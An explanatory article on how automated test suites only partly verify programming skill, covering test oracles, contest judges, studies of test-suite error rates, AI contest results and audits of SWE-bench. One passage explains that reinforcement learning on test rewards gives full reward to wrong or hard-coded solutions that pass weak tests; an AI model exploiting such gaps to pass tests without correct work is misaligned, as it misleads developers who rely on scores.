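# Software test suites as partial verifiers of programming expertise

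## What a test suite checks

A test suite is a set of automated checks on a computer program. Each check, or test, runs the program on some input and compares what happens with what should happen. Programmers write test suites to catch mistakes before users encounter them. Contest organisers also use them to rank entrants, companies to screen job applicants, and AI developers to grade and train models that write code. These other uses treat a pass as evidence that whoever wrote the program, human or machine, can program well. A test suite is a partial verifier, meaning that it gives real evidence of quality but covers only some of the qualities that matter.

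### Tests and their kinds

Suppose a program contains a function (a named piece of code that takes a value and returns another) that reports whether a given year is a leap year. A test calls the function with 2024, and the function passes if it returns "yes". A person could check this by hand at a keyboard, but a programmer who writes the check as code once can have a machine repeat it with almost no effort.

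Some professional testers object to calling this "testing." DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015) reserves that word for open-ended investigation by a person and uses "checking" for the part a machine can do alone. Most people call both "testing," but the complaint has some substance, because a suite makes only the comparisons somebody thought to write down.

Tests differ in how much of the program they run. A unit test, as defined in *SWEBOK v4* (a guide to accepted software engineering knowledge), exercises one separately testable piece in isolation, such as the leap-year function. An integration test exercises several pieces together and can expose faults that no unit test would. For example, a booking form might pass two-digit years to the leap-year function, which expects four digits, and both pieces could still pass all their unit tests. System tests, or end-to-end tests,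 run the whole program and tend to be slow. According to the "Larger Testing" chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Google confines its small tests to a single process, while its large tests have default time limits of 15 minutes or an hour, and a few run for days.

In regression testing, a programmer who has changed a program reruns tests that passed before, to find out whether the change broke something that used to work. Any unit or integration test can be a regression test, because the term refers to a test's purpose rather than its size. Suites grow partly because programmers who fix a bug often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, so that the suite will catch the bug if it returns.

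### A wrong function that passes

In the modern calendar a year divisible by four is a leap year, except that a century year counts only if 400 divides it. A programmer who remembers just the start of that rule might write this in the language Python, where the percent sign gives the remainder after division:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the suite has three tests, for 2023, 2024 and 2000.

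| Year | Correct answer | Function's answer | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | no | yes |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | yes | no |

The function passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900. The suite is reasonable, with an ordinary year, an ordinary leap year and a century year, but the test for 2000 checks the century rule less fully than it appears to. It would catch a programmer who remembered that century years are not leap years but forgot the exception for those divisible by 400. It would not catch one who forgot both rules, because the two omissions cancel out for 2000.

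### Where the expected result comes from

The right-hand side of each comparison comes from a source that software researchers call the test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a later survey, which DevelopSense quotes, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output. He said it could consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or even informal descriptions of what the program should do.

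An oracle is a way to tell whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. For leap years, it is a one-sentence rule about the calendar. It is much less clear what the oracle could be for a program that simulates the airflow over a new wing, since people wrote the program because they did not know the answer. This difficulty is called the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1980) that a full oracle is seldom attainable in practice and may not exist at all. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, illustrates her alternative, the partial oracle, with a multiplication. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 comes to, but anyone can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong.

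Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, dealt with oracles that follow from a formal specification, which states in logic or mathematics what the program must do. Another 245 derived the oracle from something already available, such as an earlier version of the same program. In 76 the oracle was implicit, on the principle that a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. The remaining 56 looked for ways to reduce the work of judging results when no automatic oracle exists and a person has to do it. This situation gets the least research, but according to the survey it is the usual one in industry, where testers mostly lack formal specifications.

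One kind of partial oracle checks a known relation between answers, so the tester doesn't need to know any single answer in advance. The leap-year pattern repeats every 400 years, so the function should give the same answer for any year and the year 400 years later. The faulty function passes this check. However, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, and the faulty function counts 100. A tester who happened to check the count instead would find the bug without thinking of 1900.

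### Why a pass is not a proof

Edsger Dijkstra gave the standard argument about the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of numbers, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

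Size makes matters worse. If each component of a program is correct with probability *p*, Dijkstra reasoned, then a program made of *N* such components is correct with a probability of something like *p<sup>N</sup>*. A hundred components, each 99% likely to be right, give a whole that is right only about 37% of the time. (That treats the components as independent, which is generous or harsh depending on the program.)

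The corollary is too strong if taken literally. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with finitely many possible inputs can in principle be tested on all of them, which would prove it correct. Howden's 1978 paper likewise set out to characterise situations in which tests amount to a formal proof. Dijkstra knew this, as his multiplier also had a finite set of inputs. His claim was about what is feasible when the tester treats the program as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs.

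The leap-year function shows how treating a program as a black box limits what tests can establish. The calendar repeats every 400 years, but 400 tests can settle whether the function is correct for every year only for someone who has read the code and seen that its answer depends only on the remainder when the year is divided by 400. Without reading the code, nobody can rule out a stray line that gives a different answer for 2038. Dijkstra concluded that programmers must structure their programs so that a reader can reason about them, and in *Structured programming* he held that a proof of correctness should rest on the program text alone. Most software has no such proof, so programmers' confidence in it must rest on a test suite and some reading of the code.

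### False acceptance and false rejection

A test suite can err by passing a wrong program, which is a false acceptance, or by failing a correct one, which is a false rejection.

The leap-year function is a false acceptance because the suite never ran the input that would have exposed the fault, though all three of its comparisons were sound. False acceptance can also happen on an input that the suite does run, if the comparison covers too little of the program's behavior. Kaner's post repeats an example from Doug Hoffman, a test automation specialist, of a program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 but takes ten hours. A test that compares only the number will pass this program.

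False rejection usually starts with a mistaken or overly narrow expected result. If the writer of the leap-year tests believed that no century year is a leap year, the test for 2000 would fail every correct function and pass a wrong one. Kaner gives another of Hoffman's cases, in which a test expects a network printer to produce a certain page within a minute. Another computer has just sent the printer a long document, so the page comes out late and the test fails, even though the printer worked correctly. A person at the printer would probably see why the page was late, but the automated test only checks whether it came out within a minute.

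Barr and colleagues define the same two errors formally, relative to a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right answer about a piece of behaviour. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle permits false acceptances, an incomplete one produces false rejections, and in general no oracle is both sound and complete. These definitions apply to one observed run at a time. Even a perfect oracle would not have caught the error that the leap-year suite missed, because no oracle can judge a run that never took place. Researchers have measured how often wrong programs get through in practice by writing further tests for programs that had already passed.

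### Two ways of being partial

Hoffman (1998) observed that test designers choose some of the possible inputs to test and some of the results to examine. A suite can fall short in either choice, and the remedies are quite different.

A suite may test a quality with too few inputs. The three leap-year tests do check correctness, but they don't cover enough years, and adding a test for 1900 fixes this. Here, which inputs are chosen matters more than how many. The faulty function is wrong in only three years out of every 400, so a suite of 100 randomly chosen years would still miss the fault a little under half the time, while someone who knows the calendar can catch it with one test.

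A test suite may not test some quality of the code at all, and then adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't help. For example, a leap-year function could consist of a hand-typed list of all 2,424 leap years from year 1 to year 9999. It would give the right answer for every year in that range, so it would pass any test of its answers for those years. An experienced programmer would still reject it, because the next person to work on the code would have to check 2,424 numbers instead of one line.

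The same programmer would expect to write code that gives correct answers and is also fast enough, secure, maintainable (others can change it easily and safely later), well designed, and suited to the user's needs. Tests check these other qualities to very different degrees.

- **Correct behaviour** is the home ground of testing, within the limits that Dijkstra described and provided that someone has an oracle.
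- **Speed** is easy to bring within reach. The programmer adds a time limit to the test, and the ten-hour sum fails. The limit does need realistic inputs, because a program that is quick on ten records may be hopeless on ten million.
- **Security** is only partly reachable. A test can replay a known attack and confirm that it fails. But the claim that no attack will succeed covers inputs that nobody has thought of yet, and an attacker goes looking for exactly those.
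- **Maintainability** mostly escapes, since it concerns changes that nobody has made yet. Running today's program on today's inputs reveals little about how hard next year's change will be. *SWEBOK v4* does list maintainability among the things that regression testing may involve, but a suite that compares outputs has no direct view of it.
- **Sound design** escapes for much the same reason. Two programs can behave identically on every input while one of them is a tangle.
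- **Fit to the user's need** is reachable with the user's help. Acceptance tests, which *SWEBOK v4* says the end users generally run or help to run, address it directly. An automated suite only compares the program with what its author took the need to be.

Dijkstra named the adaptability and manageability of programs as concerns, along with their correctness. A 2014 University of Washington lecture lists tools that analyse code without running it, correctness proofs, and code review as the usual supplements to testing. According to the lecture, none of them can guarantee quality on its own.

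### Who acts on the verdict

On most shared projects, a programmer who wants to change the main copy of the code submits a patch, which is a set of changes, as a pull request. Typically a server then runs the test suite on the patched program and posts the result. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the patch, may ask for changes, and decides whether to merge it into the main copy. Failing tests normally block a merge, but a maintainer can reject a patch that passes, and would send back one containing the list of 2,424 years. Programming contests usually have no such reader, and a solution counts if it passes hidden tests, which contestants cannot see while they write.

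Some patches now come from coding agents, which are AI models that work on a programming task over many steps. An agent reads and edits files, runs the program or its tests, and uses the output to choose the next edit. It uses the test suite during the work much as a human programmer does, and its developers often use the same suite afterwards to grade the result.

Developers also use test results to train models through reinforcement learning, which shifts a system's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher score. In the basic form, the model makes several attempts at a programming task that comes with a test suite. A machine runs the tests on each attempt and converts the outcome into a numerical reward, which may be as crude as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable and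 attempts like the low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle repeats over many tasks, and no person needs to read the code.

Rewarding a model for passing tests is inexpensive and fast enough to run at a scale that human graders could never match, but every error in the test suite also enters the training. The divisible-by-four function, the hand-typed list of leap years and the correct one-line rule would all earn a full reward from the same three tests, so these rewards don't train the model to produce the correct rule over the other two.

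## How programming contests judge solutions with hidden tests

Programming contests also use machines to judge solutions, and contestants accepted these verdicts long before anyone trained an AI model on them. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of up to three university students share one computer and have five hours to solve 10 to 13 problems. The team that solves the most wins. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students work alone on three problems a day for two days. The website Codeforces runs shorter contests several times a week and rates its users much as chess federations rate players.

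### From problem statement to verdict

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest difference between any two numbers in a list. The statement specifies the input format (the count *n*, then the *n* numbers) and what to print, and it gives a few sample inputs with their answers. It might also limit *n* to between 2 and 200,000, each number to between 0 and a billion, and the program to two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory per test. The organisers' tests must stay within the input limits, so a program need not handle an empty list.

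When a contestant submits a program, a server called the judge runs it on the hidden tests. If the program prints a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit, the judge reports which of these happened. At the ICPC a program must pass every test to count, while the IOI gives partial points. The tests stay hidden because a contestant who could see them could write a program that recognises each input and prints a stored answer.

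The problem setter, who devises the problem and its tests, writes programs to create large inputs because typing out 200,000 numbers by hand is impractical. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had AI models write the same kinds of program. A generator takes a size and a pattern, such as "200,000 numbers, all equal", and produces a matching input. A validator confirms that the input obeys every limit in the problem statement. The setter's own solution then runs on the input to produce the expected answer, so it serves as the test oracle. A program called a checker decides whether the contestant's output is right.

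Even professional setters need validators. Wang and colleagues give the example of the 2007 ICPC World Finals, where Problem J had an incorrect test case because of a setter's error. A bad input can make a correct program fail, because the program relies on the guarantees in the problem statement. Suppose a problem gives a list of tasks, some of which must wait for others, and asks for an order in which to do them. If a faulty generator makes task A wait for B and B wait for A, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense.

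A checker sometimes has to do more than compare text, as in the task problem. If none of ten tasks depends on another, there are 3,628,800 valid orders, and the setter's solution prints only one. The checker therefore confirms that every task appears exactly once in the contestant's order, after all the tasks it depends on. Some problems are interactive: the contestant's program sends queries to the judge, for instance to find a secret number. These problems need an additional program, called an interactor, to answer the queries.

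Codeforces also has a hacking phase, in which contestants can read a rival's program and submit an input meant to break it. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) count a hack as successful if the input obeys the problem statement's limits, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the rival's program fails on it.

Some hacks require mathematics. A program that has to compare many long strings may instead compare their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the strings. An attacker who reads the constants of the hash formula in the code can compute two different strings with the same hash, and the program will treat them as equal. Shi and colleagues automated this attack. It applied to only about 0.4% of the programs they examined, but it broke all of those.

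### Two wrong programs and the tests that catch them

A program can find the smallest difference between any two numbers in a list by sorting the list and comparing neighbors, because sorting puts the two closest numbers next to each other. Sorting takes roughly *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, which for 200,000 numbers is 200,000 × 17.6, or about 3.5 million. The more obvious method of comparing every number with every other takes 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion steps, or half as many if the program compares each pair only once.

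The two programs print the same answers on every list, so the judge has to tell them apart by running time. If its machine performs a billion simple steps a second, comparing every number with every other takes 40 seconds on a list of the maximum size, while sorting takes a few thousandths of a second. Any test near that size separates the two, and a time limit of one second would work as well as ten. On a list of 1,000 numbers, however, both programs finish almost instantly, so a suite with only small inputs would accept both. Someone reading the code would see that one method is better, and a large test with a time limit detects the same difference without anyone reading the code.

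The other example is a program that gives a wrong answer. A problem asks for the fewest coins that make up a given amount, with coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A contestant might write a greedy program, which keeps taking the largest coin that still fits. Most people count out change this way, and it works for many real currencies. The program is right for every amount from 1 to 5, but for 6 it gives 4 + 1 + 1, which is three coins, when 3 + 3 is only two. A setter who expects greedy solutions includes a test with the amount 6, which this program fails.

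The greedy method also fails on 10, 14, 18 and every fourth amount after that, so a few random amounts would probably catch it too. Many bugs, like the one in the leap-year function, show up much more rarely. Two random strings, for instance, will almost never share a fingerprint. To catch such bugs, the setter has to know which mistakes to test for.

The coin problem needs a proper checker if it asks for the coins themselves, because 4 + 4 + 1 and 3 + 3 + 3 are both correct ways to pay 9.

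### Why passing comes close to being correct

A contest statement is a complete specification of which inputs can occur and what the program must print for each. It is precise enough that someone could in principle restate it in logic and prove a solution correct. There are no users with unwritten requirements. The program is short, and its author usually abandons it when the contest ends, so no later programmer has to change it. Contestants get credit only for correct output within the limits. Even the hand-typed list of leap years would be a perfectly good entry if the statement guaranteed years no later than 9999.

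Dijkstra's objection still applies, since a hidden suite tries perhaps a hundred of all the possible lists. Contests can rely on such a suite anyway because it only has to catch the wrong programs that people actually write. Those programs tend to go wrong in ways that an experienced setter has seen before, such as a slow method, a tempting greedy rule or a number too large for its variable. The suite's reliability therefore depends on how contestants write programs as well as on the tests, and it could fail for a program that someone produced in an unfamiliar way.

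### How often contest tests err

Contests produce millions of programs that the official judge has accepted or rejected. Researchers can run a different test suite on these programs and count how often its verdicts match the judge's. They report the true positive rate, which is the share of correct programs that pass, and the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong programs that fail. Correct programs that fail are called false rejections, and wrong programs that pass are called false acceptances. Neither rate is enough to evaluate a suite on its own, since a suite that fails every program has a perfect true negative rate.

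Most of this research concerns substitutes for the official tests, because Codeforces and the Japanese site AtCoder keep theirs private. An influential early substitute was CodeContests, a dataset that DeepMind released in 2022 with AlphaCode, its contest-programming system. To get more tests than the public samples provided, DeepMind automatically altered existing inputs, a technique called mutation. Mutation doesn't check whether the new inputs stay within the limits in the problem statement. When Wang and colleagues ran validators over the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, only 67.1% were valid.

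Wang and colleagues then ran 1.72 million submissions, labelled correct or incorrect, to 10,166 problems. On over 4,000 problems, the CodeContests suite rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. They attribute this partly to invalid inputs and partly to missing checkers. Without a checker, a suite accepts only one answer even when a problem has several correct ones.

Their own dataset, CodeContests+, keeps all but some unusable problems and replaces the tests. With the new tests, almost twice as many problems met a given standard on both rates. Even a small version, with an average of 25 tests per problem, had over 80% more problems of acceptable quality than CodeContests, which averages 101.

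They also trained an AI model by reinforcement learning on each dataset and compared the results on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems. With the better tests, the model's score rose from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The gains are small, and better tests may not explain all of them, because the CodeContests+ training set contained only problems whose tests scored at least 0.9 on both rates.

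Two later groups measured the same datasets and got very different numbers. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 7,538 problems and about 196,000 human submissions. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems, and the table gives their figures for the half with a single correct output. Each group also built its own test suite.

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted (Zhou and colleagues) | Correct programs rejected (Zhou and colleagues) | Wrong programs accepted (Shi and colleagues) | Correct programs rejected (Shi and colleagues) |
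|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – |
| CodeHacker | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% |

For CodeContests, the likely explanation is that Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before measuring. An invalid input can make both correct and incorrect programs fail. Without such inputs, correct programs pass, but so do many incorrect programs that had failed only because of them. The low false acceptance rate that Zhou and colleagues found for CodeContests may therefore be due in large part to invalid inputs.

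This can hardly explain the gap for CodeContests+, because Shi and colleagues found 99.7% of its inputs valid. The groups used different problems and submissions, and a slower machine or a different compiler can push a correct program over a time limit. Neither paper shows which figure is more accurate. In both, every older suite accepts between one in thirteen and one in four of the wrong programs.

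All of these rates also depend on the official verdicts, because a program counts as "correct" if it passed the official hidden tests. If those tests missed a bug that a stricter suite finds, the stricter suite's rejection counts as false. Shi and colleagues argue that some of their suite's rejections are of this kind. That is plausible, because an input that meets all three conditions for a hack reveals a real bug, whatever the official verdict.

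CodeHacker uses an AI model to write tests that try to break a particular program. The model reads the code, identifies a possible weakness, checks it with small inputs, and then writes a generator for full-sized tests that exploit it. Adding the resulting tests to CodeContests+ raised the true negative rate, the share of wrong programs rejected, from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with a single right output and from 84.0% to 96.1% on the rest. CodeHacker targeted particular programs that the old tests had wrongly accepted, so wrong programs it has not analyzed may pass more often.

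Stricter tests also lowered the scores of AI models slightly. DeepSeek V3.2 went from solving 83.3% of problems to 81.6%, and the largest drop among the five configurations that Shi and colleagues tried was 3.5 points. Gemini 3.0 Flash fell behind GPT-5 Mini, but this means little because the two were within 0.2 points of each other both times.

### The expertise in the tests

Contests with an automatic judge still rely on expert judgment, but at an earlier stage. An expert marker would read each program and think of inputs that might break it. A problem setter thinks of such inputs once, before the contest, and the judge runs every submitted program on them.

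*AetherCode* (2025), a collection of 456 problems from the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, shows how much work it can take to write tests that catch wrong solutions. Its builders at ByteDance and their collaborators gathered more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones per problem. They first generated tests automatically with the method of Wang and colleagues, but some wrong solutions still passed. They then recruited 67 competitive programmers, most with Codeforces ratings above 2000, to write tests that specific wrong solutions would fail. Reviewers audited the result, each with at least three ICPC gold medals and two years of problem-setting experience.

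The finished suites accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every wrong one. These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the experts wrote tests until those particular wrong solutions failed. The builders worried about this, especially for problems with fewer than 50 wrong solutions, where a perfect score might be little indication of whether the suite would reject a new one. They used the audit to address this concern.

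Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, tried to measure the skill directly. Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, uses 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and 200 wrong submissions to each. In one task, the test writer sees a wrong program and must write a single input that makes it fail. Two human experts, tested on only 20 problems, succeeded 93.3% of the time, while the best of 19 AI models, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time. The model did worst on programs that exceed the time limit, exposing 21.2% of them, compared with 52.2% of programs that print a wrong answer.

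In the other task, the writer sees only the problem and produces up to 20 inputs to catch as many of the wrong programs as possible. Humans caught 97.2% and Qwen3-32B caught 95.7%, so a model could apparently already cover the common mistakes about as well as a person. Finding the flaw in one particular program required understanding that program, which the models mostly failed to do.

Models have since become better at finding inputs that make wrong programs fail. Shi and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 wrong programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests, and it broke 64.8% of them. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it broke 23.8%, which suggests that breaking a program takes much the same thinking as solving the problem. These figures aren't comparable with those for TestCase-Eval, because the programs differ and the model could revise its input after a failed attempt.

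AutoCode, built by Zhou and colleagues, goes further by giving a model the setter's whole job. The model writes 10 valid inputs, 30 that only just break the rules, and three candidate validators. AutoCode keeps the validator that most accurately separates the valid inputs from the invalid ones. The tests cover every very small input, along with random and extreme inputs and others designed to make slow methods run as slowly as possible. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones 98.7% of the time. AI models wrote all the programs in that trial, so it doesn't show how well the tests catch human mistakes. In a trial with human programs on 7,538 problems, the figure was 91.1%, but that trial also used different problems and a different model to write the tests.

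So for most problems, a human expert no longer has to create the tests. Shi and colleagues needed people to write or repair the validator or checker in under 5% of cases, mainly where the checking is itself a hard problem. For example, a problem statement might guarantee that some route on a road map visits every town exactly once. The validator has to confirm this for every input, which is known to be difficult for large maps.

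### How AI systems do in contests

In September 2025 *AetherCode* argued that AI models were still significantly behind the best human contestants, though later contest results have made that argument outdated. The strongest model in its comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 35.5% of the problems on a single attempt.

OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, which no human team did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, GPT-5 solved eleven of them, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the same event. At the IOI, OpenAI's 2024 system narrowly missed a bronze medal, and its 2025 system ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

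In 2026 an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an event that OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E. The system took about three hours to solve problem D and longer to solve E. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that six months earlier its systems could not have solved most of the problems.

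At the IOI in August 2026, an Nvidia model specialised for contests, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 points out of 600, as Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The gold threshold was 361.12. The best score among the nearly 400 human contestants was 498.27, which *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) also reports. Ginsburg believes that no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set. The developers reported the AI score themselves, and they say the system worked during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students.

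Those limits don't cover computing power, and Nvidia's results on the previous year's problems show how much extra computing can raise a score. After training, a smaller model in the same family scored 291 points on the IOI 2025 set. When the developers let it generate, evaluate and refine many different solutions, it scored 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. A human contestant can write only a few programs in five hours.

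Contests have not changed how they judge programs. They run the same hidden tests whether an AI or a student wrote the program, and the results don't show which. A verdict is therefore evidence about a person only if somebody controls how that person worked, and whether contest skill predicts skill in a programming job is a separate question. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of Codeforces users, reports that the ICPC and IOI finals take place in person, under supervision and without AI. Rated contests on Codeforces are unsupervised, and until September 14, 2024, no rule there restricted AI use during a contest.

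## How tests judge a change to real software when requirements go unstated

A contest problem specifies the correct output for every input. A change to real software usually starts from a vaguer description, such as a user's complaint that a button does nothing. Both the programmer and whoever writes tests for the change have to work out what the user wants. AI developers still use tests to grade coding agents on such changes, and audits have found many tests that fail correct work.

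### From a merged pull request to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of such tasks, built from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A GitHub user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue, a public note that others can comment on. Someone may then write a patch and submit it as a pull request. In each SWE-bench task, an AI model starts with the code as it was before the maintainers merged that patch and has to write its own patch for the issue.

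1. The builders collected about 93,000 pull requests. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407.
2. They split each pull request into its changes to the tests and its changes to everything else. The second part is the reference solution, or gold patch.
3. They restored the project's code to its state before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again.
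4. They compared the two runs. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that a patch breaks nothing else. A task needed at least one fail-to-pass test, and 2,294 tasks survived.
5. The model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. A grading program applies the model's patch and runs both sets of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

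If the faulty leap-year function were in one of these projects, the issue might be a report that the function treats 1900 as a leap year. The test for 1900 would be fail-to-pass, and the tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 would be pass-to-pass.

Real tasks are much larger. On average, an issue has 195 words, a project has 438,000 lines of non-test code, and a gold patch changes about 33 lines. The best model Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

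### Tests written for one solution

The fail-to-pass tests came from the same pull request as the gold patch, and usually the same person wrote both. That person knew what the finished code did and wanted to keep that behavior from changing. Such tests are useful to the project, but they can fail a different patch that resolves the issue equally well.

Jimenez and colleagues foresaw one form of this problem. A test may call a new function by the name used in the gold patch, and an agent that sees only the issue is unlikely to guess that name. They therefore discarded tasks whose tests, when run on the old code, produced errors typical of a missing name. This filter doesn't catch tests that depend on other choices the issue leaves open, such as the wording of a message.

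Suppose a user of a photo program writes, "When I upload an empty file, the program crashes. It should show an error message." A maintainer makes the program show "Upload failed: file is empty" and adds a test that checks for those exact words. An agent working from the same report makes the program show "The file you chose is empty." The agent's patch fixes the crash and shows an error message, but it fails the test. A test that checked only that the program showed an error message and kept running would have passed both patches.

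Bad work can also pass the tests when a requirement goes unstated. Suppose a company asks for a button that exports its customer list as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. The tests export a few customers, including one named José, read the file back and confirm that every name is intact. Then someone in the office opens the file in a spreadsheet program and sees "JosÃ©". The export stores "é" as two bytes under the UTF-8 standard, but the spreadsheet program reads the file under an older standard, in which those bytes stand for two separate characters. The tests didn't catch this because they read the file as UTF-8 too. Nobody had written down that the file must open properly in the office's spreadsheet program, because the people who asked for the export took that for granted.

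Many spreadsheet programs read the names correctly if the file starts with a three-byte marker. But if a test compares the whole file with a stored copy, adding the marker makes that test fail, so only the export that users can't use would pass the suite.

Real tasks contain failures like the one with the error message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out. The test requires a warning, in exact words, that states when "copy" became deprecated and when support for it will end, both by version number. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the maintainers settled the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics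 for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar case, an issue about a crash on an out-of-range year. The gold patch returns "0-0-0" for such a year, and the tests require that text even though the issue never mentions it.

### Screening out the unfair tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench scores to help judge how well its models could work on their own, as part of assessing their risks. Unfair tests would make the models look less capable than they were, so in 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks.

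Three developers independently rated each task for two problems, an underspecified issue and fail-to-pass tests that could reject valid solutions, on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings for each problem and removed any task with a 2 or a 3. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. With other faults included, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them as SWE-bench Verified.

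These percentages probably overstate the problem, because one severe rating out of three was enough to remove a task. OpenAI called the filter likely overzealous. Still, scores rose sharply after the screening. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

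### The February 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of coding agents. In the six months to early 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models and reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

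In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required details of the gold patch that a correct solution need not share. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make the diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the gold patch introduced but which does not appear in the issue, so a patch without a function of that name fails before any test checks its diagrams. The original SWE-bench filter should have removed this kind of task, and the 2024 human screening also failed to remove it.

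Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for things the description left out. In one task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function. The task description covers only the third, in which the function misses zero as a solution to certain equations. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

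OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its second reason was evidence that models had seen some of the original fixes in training.

### Sixty percent or four percent?

The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI examined, all of which a strong model had trouble with. A task with an unfair test is far more likely to end up in that group than one with a fair test. As *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* points out, the rate therefore does not carry over to the whole benchmark, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it that way. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share may be somewhat higher, since OpenAI did not review the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests cannot be rejecting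 most correct solutions.

Another check of the whole benchmark gives a similar figure. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a tool called PAIChecker found that the pull request does not match the issue in 13.6% of the Verified tasks. The two figures measure different things, because this one counts only one source of unfair tests and a mismatch does not necessarily lead to a false rejection.

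METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found far fewer false rejections in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study was mainly about patches that pass, but maintainers also looked at 31 AI-written patches that had failed the SWE-bench Verified tests. These patches covered 27 issues, and only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that the maintainers considered valid.

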